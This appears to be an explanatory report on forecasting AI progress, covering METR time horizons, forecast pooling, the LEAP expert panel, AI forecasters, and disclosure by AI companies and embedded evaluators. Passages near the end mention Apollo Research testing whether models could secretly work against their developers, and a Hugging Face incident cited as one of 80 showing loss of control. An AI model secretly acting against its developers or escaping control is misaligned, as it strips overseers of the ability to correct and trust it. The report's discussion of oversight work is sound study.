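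Some of the remaining gap arises because the two scales are based on different people's speeds. METR times generally skilled professionals, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times as fast. Suppose METR's testers need ten hours for a job that an OpenAI engineer who knows the code would finish in one. An AI agent that can just manage the job has a ten-hour horizon on METR's scale and a one-hour horizon on OpenAI's. A full factor of ten would reduce Naam's gaps to factors of about 3.3 and 4.1, or roughly two doublings. But ten is the upper end of the estimate, so the gap left over is probably larger.

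OpenAI's task lengths are also estimates, and METR's estimates have sometimes been far off. If OpenAI's errors go in both directions, they make the success rates noisier without changing them much. But agents will look weaker than they are if OpenAI's staff consistently underestimate how long tasks take people.

METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's employees choose what to hand to an agent. They may avoid work that they expect an agent to fail, which raises the success rate. As agents improve, employees may also give them harder work of the same length, which lowers the success rate. Success rates inside the company can therefore rise more slowly than the models' ability.

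The choice of 80% success has a large effect on how fast progress looks. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, gives these rough horizons:

| Month | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 50 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 15 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly moved, which supports Naam's claim that it is growing much more slowly than the forecasts implied. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than the four-month doubling that several analysts had found on METR's tasks. Three of these four values fall below two hours, outside the range covered by the success rates used to calculate them, so they are only approximate. Still, they show that slow growth at 80% can coincide with fast growth at 50%.

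One likely reason is that some real tasks fail however short they are. Suppose 15% of requests fail because they are too ambiguous or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent then has to complete 94% of the rest. An improvement that helps mainly with long tasks would barely change the 80% horizon, while clearer instructions or better tools could lengthen it suddenly without a new model.

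The success rates also leave out work that people and agents do together. An agent that finishes most of a task but needs one correction counts as a failure, though it may have saved its user hours. OpenAI surveyed researchers on what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that agents are much more useful than a 16-minute horizon implies.

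METR and the forecasters Naam criticises had already accepted part of his argument. Naam acknowledges that METR knew its task lengths reflected generally skilled people, and that *AI 2027* warned of a possible gap between benchmark time and real time. The AI Futures Project also allows for a gap in practice, because Kokotajlo assumes that an AI able to replace a company's software engineers would need an 80% horizon of a year on METR's scale. That is about 2,000 working hours, or about 60 hours of real work after dividing by Naam's factor of 33. A forecast with such a high requirement can be right even if Naam's factor is correct.

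Naam therefore argues convincingly that an hour on METR's chart is not equivalent to an hour of work at an AI company. If a forecast already allows for this gap, it would lose little accuracy if the gap stayed constant but much more if it widened. Models could then reach a one-year benchmark horizon while still failing at real tasks that take people a few days. OpenAI's seven months of data support a widening gap at 80% success, but only weakly at 50%.

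### Time saved and software shipped

Another way to find out how much AI helps is to compare people who use it with people who don't. METR's 2025 trial found that AI increased experienced programmers' working time by 19%, although they had expected it to cut that time by 24%. Time horizons were rising exponentially in the same period, so a forecaster who treated them as a measure of time saved would have wrongly predicted that AI would speed these programmers up.

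METR repeated the study with newer models, and in early 2026 it reported signs that AI was now speeding developers up materially. But the experiment had become unreliable because some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, as they didn't want to do that work without AI. They expected AI to help most on the tasks they withheld, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data showed.

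Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes for a task without AI, but with agents finishes three such tasks in parallel in 90 minutes. Each task takes 50% longer from start to finish, even though the developer completes twice as much work per hour. METR is looking for other methods, including automatic analysis of coding agents' logs.

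Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's own impressions. METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. METR advises scepticism about the size of the effect, with good reason, since the developers in its trial wrongly believed that AI had saved them time.

People can also write much more code without shipping much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity far more than software releases. Suppose a team spends 40% of its time writing code and the rest on work such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and fixing faults. If AI makes only the coding three times as fast, the whole job still takes 73% as long as before, so the team can release software just 36% faster. A forecast of new products based on the amount of code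 would therefore be much too high unless AI sped up the other work too.

### Which forecasts a score can support

People have drawn far broader conclusions from METR's chart than it can support. The news article *How do you measure an AI boom?* points out that the chart measures neither how many jobs AI can replace nor how likely an AI takeover is, although some chief executives have changed their strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. Benchmark scores are still useful for narrower forecasts:

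| Claim about the near future | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The next model will score higher on this test | Past scores on the same test, with room left for improvement |
| Models will handle more software tasks that a computer can check | Scores on several tests, including tasks their developers could not train on |
| Agents will complete a company's four-hour tasks alone | Success rates on that company's own tasks |
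| Agents will make its staff twice as productive | A trial, or measurements of finished work |
| AI will choose good research directions | Expert ratings, and later results from the research |

Forecasters can also predict a measure of real work directly. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 percentage points in seven months, and a straight line through the start and end figures reaches about 72% in June 2027. A forecasting question would have to specify the method for estimating success, because OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports. Even with a fixed method, the rate could stall while the models keep improving if researchers use the better agents for harder work.

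## What pooling forecasts can and cannot add

Forecasters will rarely agree on a figure such as the success rate of OpenAI's agents next June. Averaging their answers is easy and usually works better than picking one forecaster at random. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the forecasters share, and in 2026 many AI forecasters made the same mistake of expecting too little progress.

### Combining several probabilities

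Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. The average is 33% and the median, or middle answer, is 30%. Another common method combines odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three answers become odds of 0.11, 0.43 and 1.5, and their geometric mean is:

(0.11 × 0.43 × 1.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.41

Odds of 0.41 correspond to a probability of 29%. The three methods nearly agree here, but they can differ widely for rare events. If the forecasts are 1%, 1% and 50%, the average is 17%, the geometric mean of odds gives about 4%, and the median is 1%. Anyone who publishes a pooled probability of a disaster should therefore say how they calculated it.

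Under the Brier score, a plain average of several forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts score on average. If the event in the first example happens, the three forecasters receive penalties of 0.81, 0.49 and 0.16, which average 0.49, while the pooled forecast of 33% receives 0.44. The forecaster who said 60% does better than the pool, so averaging protects against choosing a bad forecaster but doesn't match the best one.

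An average can also be too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts can be miscalibrated. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each run a separate test that is right 80% of the time. If both tests point to the event, each forecaster rightly says 80%, so their average is 80%. But if the tests are independent, the two results together raise the chance to 94%. If both forecasters had read the same test result, 80% would be correct. Whoever combines forecasts therefore has to judge how much evidence the forecasters share.

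Past results can help correct new forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by the prediction platform Metaculus, describes a statistical correction that improved AI systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. That gain is small, and estimating such a correction requires many resolved questions. So far, few questions about AI progress have been resolved.

### Errors that everyone shares

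Let σ² be the variance of one forecaster's error, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two forecasters on the same question. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding people reduces only the second term. The square root of the result gives the typical error, shown here as a share of one forecaster's:

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
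|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 90% |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, pooling a hundred forecasts gives a typical error only about 10% smaller than a single forecaster's, and the first ten forecasts provide nearly all of that improvement. Pooling averages out individual mistakes, such as one person's misreading of a chart, but not errors caused by ignorance that everyone shares.

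Forecasters of AI progress seem to share much of their error. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced an apparent solution in September. Some experts see the underestimates of recent years as a single large miss that affected many questions, and expect forecasts to improve. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies works badly for AI. Only the second explanation is a reason to raise all of next year's forecasts.

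Epidemiologists have pooled forecasts on a much larger scale. During the pandemic, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts for the United States from many research teams and combined them. The combined forecast was more consistently accurate than the individual models, whose performance varied widely. But forecasts of case numbers were least reliable when infections were rising or falling quickly, which is when hospitals most needed them, and combining the models did not solve this. The teams all used much the same recent data. People who forecast AI have the same difficulty when a trend breaks, and they don't get new results every week to learn from.

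### How the expert panel works

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, is the most detailed attempt to collect such forecasts about AI. Its first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It plans to run the panel for three years, according to its *Introducing LEAP*.

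About once a month, participants receive a survey of five or six questions with written resolution criteria and, where they exist, past values. For most quantities, they give a median and their 25th and 75th percentiles. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the typical superforecaster spent 90. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and adds prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

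Experts who accept an invitation to forecast may differ from those who decline. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of the invited group but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave underrepresented groups more weight, which hardly changed the results. However, weighting only gives more influence to the company employees who responded, without adding what their absent colleagues know.

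The panel also records how much its members disagree. In the first survey, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts expected 9% or less and another quarter expected 30% or more. Across all questions where participants could express uncertainty, 51% of the total variation came from differences between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found few systematic differences between the four professions, so averaging across professions probably removes little more error than averaging within one.

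Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can show whether their opinions have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so a change in membership can't explain the increases. The increases are modest, though, and about three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

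Careful design doesn't prevent every mistake. Another question asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute originally reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" could answer 23% while thinking there was almost no chance that most of the panel would choose it. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem. A larger panel would not have fixed the error, because the question measured the share of panellists expected to choose "rapid", not the probability of rapid progress.

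### Agreeing on indicators in advance

An average of two opposing views may be a number that nobody believes. Researchers can instead ask both sides which near-term events would change their minds. In one project, eleven people sceptical of catastrophic risk, nine of them superforecasters and two AI specialists, spent eight weeks looking for such events with people who were more concerned. For most of the candidates, the outcome would be known by 2030.

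METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a related approach in a 2025 pilot with 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports their forecasts of whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The researchers measured progress by growth in "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better methods. If a company uses twice as much computing power, and its new methods need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

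| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme social outcomes | above 18% | below 0.5% |

If AI models succeeded at month-long projects, most of the disagreement about acceleration would disappear. Very high scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks last about a day, would remove less of it, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. Knowing this could help funders decide which new tests to pay for.

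But the indicator narrows the gap only if AI succeeds. Suppose the superforecasters gave AI a 25% chance of success. To keep their overall forecast at 8%, they would have to lower it to just under 5% if AI failed, while the experts would stay near 20%. The gap would grow from 12 percentage points to about 15. Group medians need not follow this arithmetic exactly, but an indicator that both groups agreed on can still leave them further apart.

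Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the extreme outcomes, which included a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Even a tenfold acceleration would not have brought their forecasts together. Averaging the two groups' forecasts of 0.5% and 18% gives about 9%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 3%, and neither result represents the view of either group. The groups also interpreted the question differently. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply human-level general AI, while superforecasters were divided on this.

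The pilot had 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so a different group could easily have produced different medians. METR presents the medians as suggestive only. Its later estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before covers only one company, so it doesn't answer the question posed in the pilot either.

Other opponents have written down what they already agree on. In 2025, several people behind *AI 2027* wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society more gradually. They all expected models to saturate existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. Because both sides made these predictions, they will be right or wrong together, and the outcome won't show which side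 understands AI better. To settle their argument, they need an indicator on which they expect different results.

### How good AI forecasters are

AI systems could make it affordable to produce large numbers of forecasts. The more successful entrants in Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament for AI forecasters spent about $1.40 per question, far less than a team of superforecasters costs.

Whether AI systems forecast as accurately as superforecasters is still in dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with questions from prediction markets and about data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches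 for recent information and combines the answers of several models.

The superforecasters' answers date from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates how they would compare on newer questions but acknowledges that these estimates get less reliable over time. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is reasonable. A reader commenting on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* makes the opposite complaint. ForecastBench compares one AI system with the median of many superforecasters, which usually beats most of them individually, so a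 system that matches the median has probably overtaken most superforecasters working alone.

On the market questions, AI systems can see the current market price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the prices they had received, using results up to 11 August. After allowing for the number of comparisons, it found that none clearly beat the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. An AI system that repeats the market price can look very accurate, but it adds nothing to a pool that already includes the price.

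Metaculus has compared teams of its best human forecasters with teams of the best AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knew yet. The human teams scored higher in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the differences was small enough to be chance. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026.

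These results are compatible because the team comparisons used AI systems more than a year older than those in the September contest, and because first place among hundreds of entrants requires luck as well as skill. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such tournament results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. AI systems have shown that they can compete with very good human forecasters on short-term questions about general events, but not yet that they are clearly better than a team of the best people.

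Shared errors also limit the gains from pooling AI systems' forecasts. In Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the winners combined several forecasts. Some developers choose models from different companies because their errors overlap less. Asking one model to answer as several personalities brought little or no improvement, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

Panellists' errors may also become more alike if they all consult the same AI system. In an experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved the accuracy of participants' forecasts by 24% to 28%. If such help reduced each panellist's typical error by a quarter but raised the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to 0.9, the pooled forecast of a 100-person panel would be no more accurate than before.

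### Conditional questions and scientific advances

A government considering whether to delay the release of new models needs a conditional forecast of what would happen if it did. AI systems did poorly on conditional forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier test. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts from AI.

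Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the government's question, because governments might delay releases mainly when incidents are already becoming more common. The institute's researchers use Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI can tell causation from correlation. They can return to the same saved position, change one thing and play on from there many times, which nobody can do with real policies.

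Forecasts of AI progress itself are another weak point. The institute's experts said that telling an AI forecaster to assume very fast progress doesn't produce useful policy forecasts, because the system raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time on advances that came after its training data ended, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, all six models scored close to 50%, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. GPT-5.4's predicted dates were also 9.5 months too late on average.

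The test's design partly explains why the forecast dates were too late. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025 and the last advances date from March 2026, so a forecast for a future date could be at most about seven months too early but years too late. The test also leaves out advances that took longer than expected, because they hadn't happened yet. LLaMA 3.3, an older model that did worst on the technical questions, scored best on dates. A good score on dates may therefore reflect a habit of naming early dates more than insight.

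The near-chance results on whether an advance would happen are harder to dismiss. But Wu and colleagues tested general models, mostly without web access, and the models' results improved when they were given more information from before the cutoff. A specialised system that searches for evidence and combines several models might do better. Nobody has shown that such a system can reliably forecast advances in AI research, as a company or ministry preparing for 2027 would need it to.

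### RAND's proposals

RAND, a US research organisation, has suggested how to strengthen forecasting as a whole. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, make five proposals for better infrastructure:

| Proposal | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Use a wider range of methods | Bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to challenge common assumptions |
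| Check influential models independently | Test their assumptions and compare their predictions with events |
| Evaluate capabilities continuously | Renew questions often, keep some tests secret and track real-world work |
| Monitor more frequently | Follow several indicators in real time instead of relying on annual reviews |
| Track how much AI speeds up AI research | Have companies measure this internally in formats they could later share |

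Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. The proposals are arguments about what should help, and nobody has compared forecasts made with and without them.

Existing evidence supports some of the proposed benefits of coordination better than others. Independent checks have already proved useful, since an outside reanalysis of METR's data showed that the doubling time was much more reliable than the individual time horizons. It is less certain that a wider range of experts would help, because the four professions in LEAP made similar forecasts. New disciplines would help only if they brought different evidence or methods, and RAND itself values structured disagreement above consensus.

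There is a good case for surveying forecasters more often. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked experts to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year, and their median answer was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, already close to the year-end forecast. A monthly panel can record such a surprise in its next survey, but an annual one might miss it for most of a year.

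RAND also recommends that governments decide in advance what would make them change their plans. Two possible triggers are AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI largely automating more than half of AI research. Officials could agree on a response to either without first agreeing on when it will happen. They would still need someone to measure whether it had happened, but outsiders can't observe how much of a company's research AI has automated. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to share such measurements on their own because of competition and possible regulation, so they suggest voluntary industry commitments or agreements arranged with a government's help.

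## What companies, evaluators and governments could share

A company can reveal how fast its models are improving without explaining how it trains them. Much of the information forecasters lack is simple, such as when a model finished training or how it scored on a known test. How much this information would help depends on who receives it and how soon.

### Disclosures that would help forecasters

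| What forecasters don't know | What a company could share | Who could receive it, and how often | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good internal models are | Scores of its best internal model, with the date training ended | The public, every quarter | Roughly what the next public models will do, and whether the trend has changed |
| Why models are improving | Growth in training compute | A government in exact figures and the public as a range, twice a year | How much progress comes from more computing power |
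| How much AI contributes to research | Agents' success rates on real research tasks, always measured the same way | An auditor in full and the public in summary, every quarter | Whether the feedback from AI to AI research is getting stronger |
| Whether companies' scores are comparable | Access for one evaluator to run the same secret tasks on every company's models | The evaluator, with public scores twice a year | Whether a speed-up at one company extends to the others |
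| How well a company predicts its own models | Forecasts recorded before the result | An auditor at once, and the public after the result | How far to trust the company's expectations |

The intervals are only illustrative, but a forecast for the next eighteen months gains little from figures that arrive once a year.

METR's November review of Anthropic came close to the first of these disclosures by giving the months in which three unreleased models had finished training. Quarterly figures in this form would let forecasters correct for the release lag. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 index points a year, a three-month-old score is about seven points too low.

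Forecasters often need only a range for compute. Suppose a forecaster estimates from test scores that a company's effective compute grew twelvefold in a year. If the company reveals only that its training compute grew by a factor of three to five, better methods must have contributed a factor of 2.4 to 4. The forecaster could then consider how long the company can keep adding chips at that rate.

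AI's contribution to research is harder to measure. Agents that complete more tasks don't necessarily make models improve faster, and staff surveys are unreliable. A company could get better evidence by taking AI agents away from randomly chosen teams for two weeks and recording how many planned experiments each team finished. The trial would be expensive, given how much OpenAI's researchers said they would give up to keep their agents.

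Testing every company's models on the same tasks would help explain why METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell when METR included other companies' models. If one evaluator ran the tests with secret tasks and the same harness, the results would depend less on how closely each company tunes its models to public benchmarks. The evaluator would have to keep the tasks out of the companies' logs, or developers could later train on them.

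Anthropic already forecasts the metrics of its future models and showed METR some of these forecasts. To prove later that it hadn't changed a forecast, a company could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast's text. The code doesn't reveal the text, but once the company releases the text, anyone can check that the two match. If the forecast is only a score, an outsider could find it by trying every possible number, so the company has to add a long random string to the text before computing the code. If the company publishes ten codes and later reveals only six forecasts, readers will know that it withheld four.

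After enough results, forecasters could correct for the company's usual error. If its models beat its predictions by three points on average, forecasters could add three points to the next prediction. But the company can influence the outcome, for example by tuning a model until it reaches the predicted score.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors whose access to staff and data is similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had started work by 15 October. This work is separate from METR's 11-week review of the company's pace.

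NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing what was redacted.

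Other evaluators get less access than METR, which has the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works on these terms and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

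METR will publish its risk assessments, so forecasters may learn about models that customers can't use yet. They probably won't learn how much computing power went into those models, because Anthropic treats compute and training information as commercially sensitive.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's Sam Altman matched Anthropic's promise in September. OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

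| Assessor | What it examines | Limit on what the public will learn |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The first phase covers one training run |
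| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

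Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors may ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

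thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the projects are worthwhile but don't fulfil the pledge, and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If they lead to broader assessments in 2027, the slow start will matter less. OpenAI and Transluce already plan a follow-up of about eight weeks early in the year, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. That information would help anyone forecasting releases.

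For now, people who forecast capabilities will learn little from the four projects, because all of them examine how models behave or how OpenAI monitors them. People who forecast incidents could learn more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model, because the problematic behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo's team of six will spend four months looking for such behaviour in training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of its models, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

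To forecast from Apollo's findings, outsiders would need to know how much activity the team examined as well as how many problems it found. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, describes the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The rate of incidents would be a thousand times higher if those 80 came from a thousand agent runs than if they came from a million.

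OpenAI has published some of its own capability data. Mother Jones reports that the company's November research contained richer data than METR's report on Anthropic. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI's rate of progress had risen only slightly. The two companies may be progressing at different rates, or their measures may differ in ways that only a common set of tasks would reveal.

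### Official reports and reporting laws

The UK's AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines the results for models released up to October 2025. The report is useful to forecasters because AISI runs many of its own tests instead of relying on the companies' scores. But it shows only the best result so far, and does not compare developers or cover models still in training.

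AISI estimates from outside data that models anyone can download are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap still holds, abilities that first appeared in closed models in December 2026 should appear in downloadable models between April and August 2027.

The International AI Safety Report draws on published research and has the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The October 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues gave readers new findings before the next annual edition. The longest 50% time horizon had roughly tripled between January and August. The update also reported that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs, which would have surprised anyone who forecast from compute alone.

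Some laws require developers to provide information about models before their release, but governments receive most of it in confidence. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will use more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That threshold is low by 2026 standards, so a notification shows that a large model is coming but not how capable it will be. The developer must also record the computing power used in training and give the record to the Commission's AI Office on request.

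California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Incident reports could eventually give forecasters a base rate for such incidents, but they don't show how capable the next model will be.

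| Source | Models covered | What the public learns about future capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Internal and released | Possibly a good deal, after redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Internal and released | Little, because they study behaviour and monitoring |
| AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Released | Past trends to extend |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly released | Past trends, with expert interpretation |
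| EU notifications and compute records | In training and released | Little, because the details go to the Commission |
| California's risk summaries | Internal | Little, because the summaries go to the state |

### The consortium proposed in 2023

An earlier plan would have combined much of this work in one organisation. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, found only six outside organisations publicly known to evaluate such risks. They thought the evaluators were too few and not independent enough, put effort into the wrong places, and faced barriers to sharing what they knew. Their proposed consortium of developers and outside evaluators would decide which tests mattered most, delegate them and accredit the organisations that ran them.

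A central consortium would also reduce the number of separate agreements. Five developers, six evaluators and four regulators would need 74 agreements if each had one with every organisation outside its own group, but only 15 if each had one with the consortium instead.

The proposal aimed to manage risks, not to improve forecasts, but a consortium could have run common tests and chosen the evaluators itself. However, developers would have belonged to the body that organised their own assessment, and if it had chosen poor tests, every evaluator would have used them.

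In 2026, companies were instead negotiating with evaluators one by one. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for giving its four assessors very different amounts of time and access. METR has worked towards part of what the consortium would have done. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess each company regularly and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. These could cover models that don't exist yet, because METR intended to use extrapolation as well as tests. METR has since piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

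### Trade secrets and competition law

McCandlish defends Anthropic's redactions on the grounds that they keep competitors from learning how to go faster. That defence applies mainly to training methods. A test score and its date reveal no method, but they can still help competitors by showing that a result is possible. If the company also reveals that it used little computing power, competitors learn that better methods exist and are worth looking for. A company that learns it is behind may also cut its safety testing short to catch up. McCandlish calls the redactions a tradeoff that Anthropic is still weighing.

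Delaying publication can reduce these risks. A score that Anthropic publishes three months late is less useful to a competitor deciding what to train next, but forecasters can still use it to check whether the trend has changed. Delays hurt forecasts more when progress is fast.

Competition authorities may also consider it illegal for competitors to privately exchange plans for future models and spending, because the exchange makes it easier to coordinate prices or output. In other industries, an independent body often collects such figures and publishes only totals.

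Publishing only totals gives companies little confidentiality because there are so few frontier companies. If two companies report their training compute and the body publishes the sum, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With four companies, each learns the sum of the other three, which roughly reveals the largest figure if one of them is much larger than the rest. Publishing broad ranges to everyone at once would be safer than a private exchange, though companies would still need legal advice on figures about future plans.

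### Evaluators who depend on the companies

An evaluator that criticises a company may lose its access, and the company can often choose who assesses it. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with bank examiners, but Mother Jones points out that METR's access depends on the company's policies.

METR takes no payment from the companies for this work, but it disclosed that one co-author of its Anthropic review received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR's new rules would require that co-author to withdraw. No METR employees held Anthropic shares at the time, but some have close social ties to people at AI companies.

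METR criticised Anthropic's public risk report despite these ties, and the ties don't make its findings wrong. The larger problem for forecasters is that companies can prevent assessments. If companies admitted evaluators only when the results would be reassuring, every published assessment could be accurate and the overall picture would still be too reassuring. A legal right of access would reduce this bias, especially if someone other than the company chose the evaluator.

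Evaluators also need enough time. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers had a total of six days on site at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Disclosure before a share sale

METR published its review in the month when Anthropic planned to go public, in what ETV Bharat said could be the largest initial public offering ever. A company about to go public has a reason to publicise rapid progress, which promises revenue, and to play down dangers that might bring regulation. Outsiders reading the redacted report can't rule out that Anthropic chose its redactions to suit investors, though the timing is not evidence that it did.

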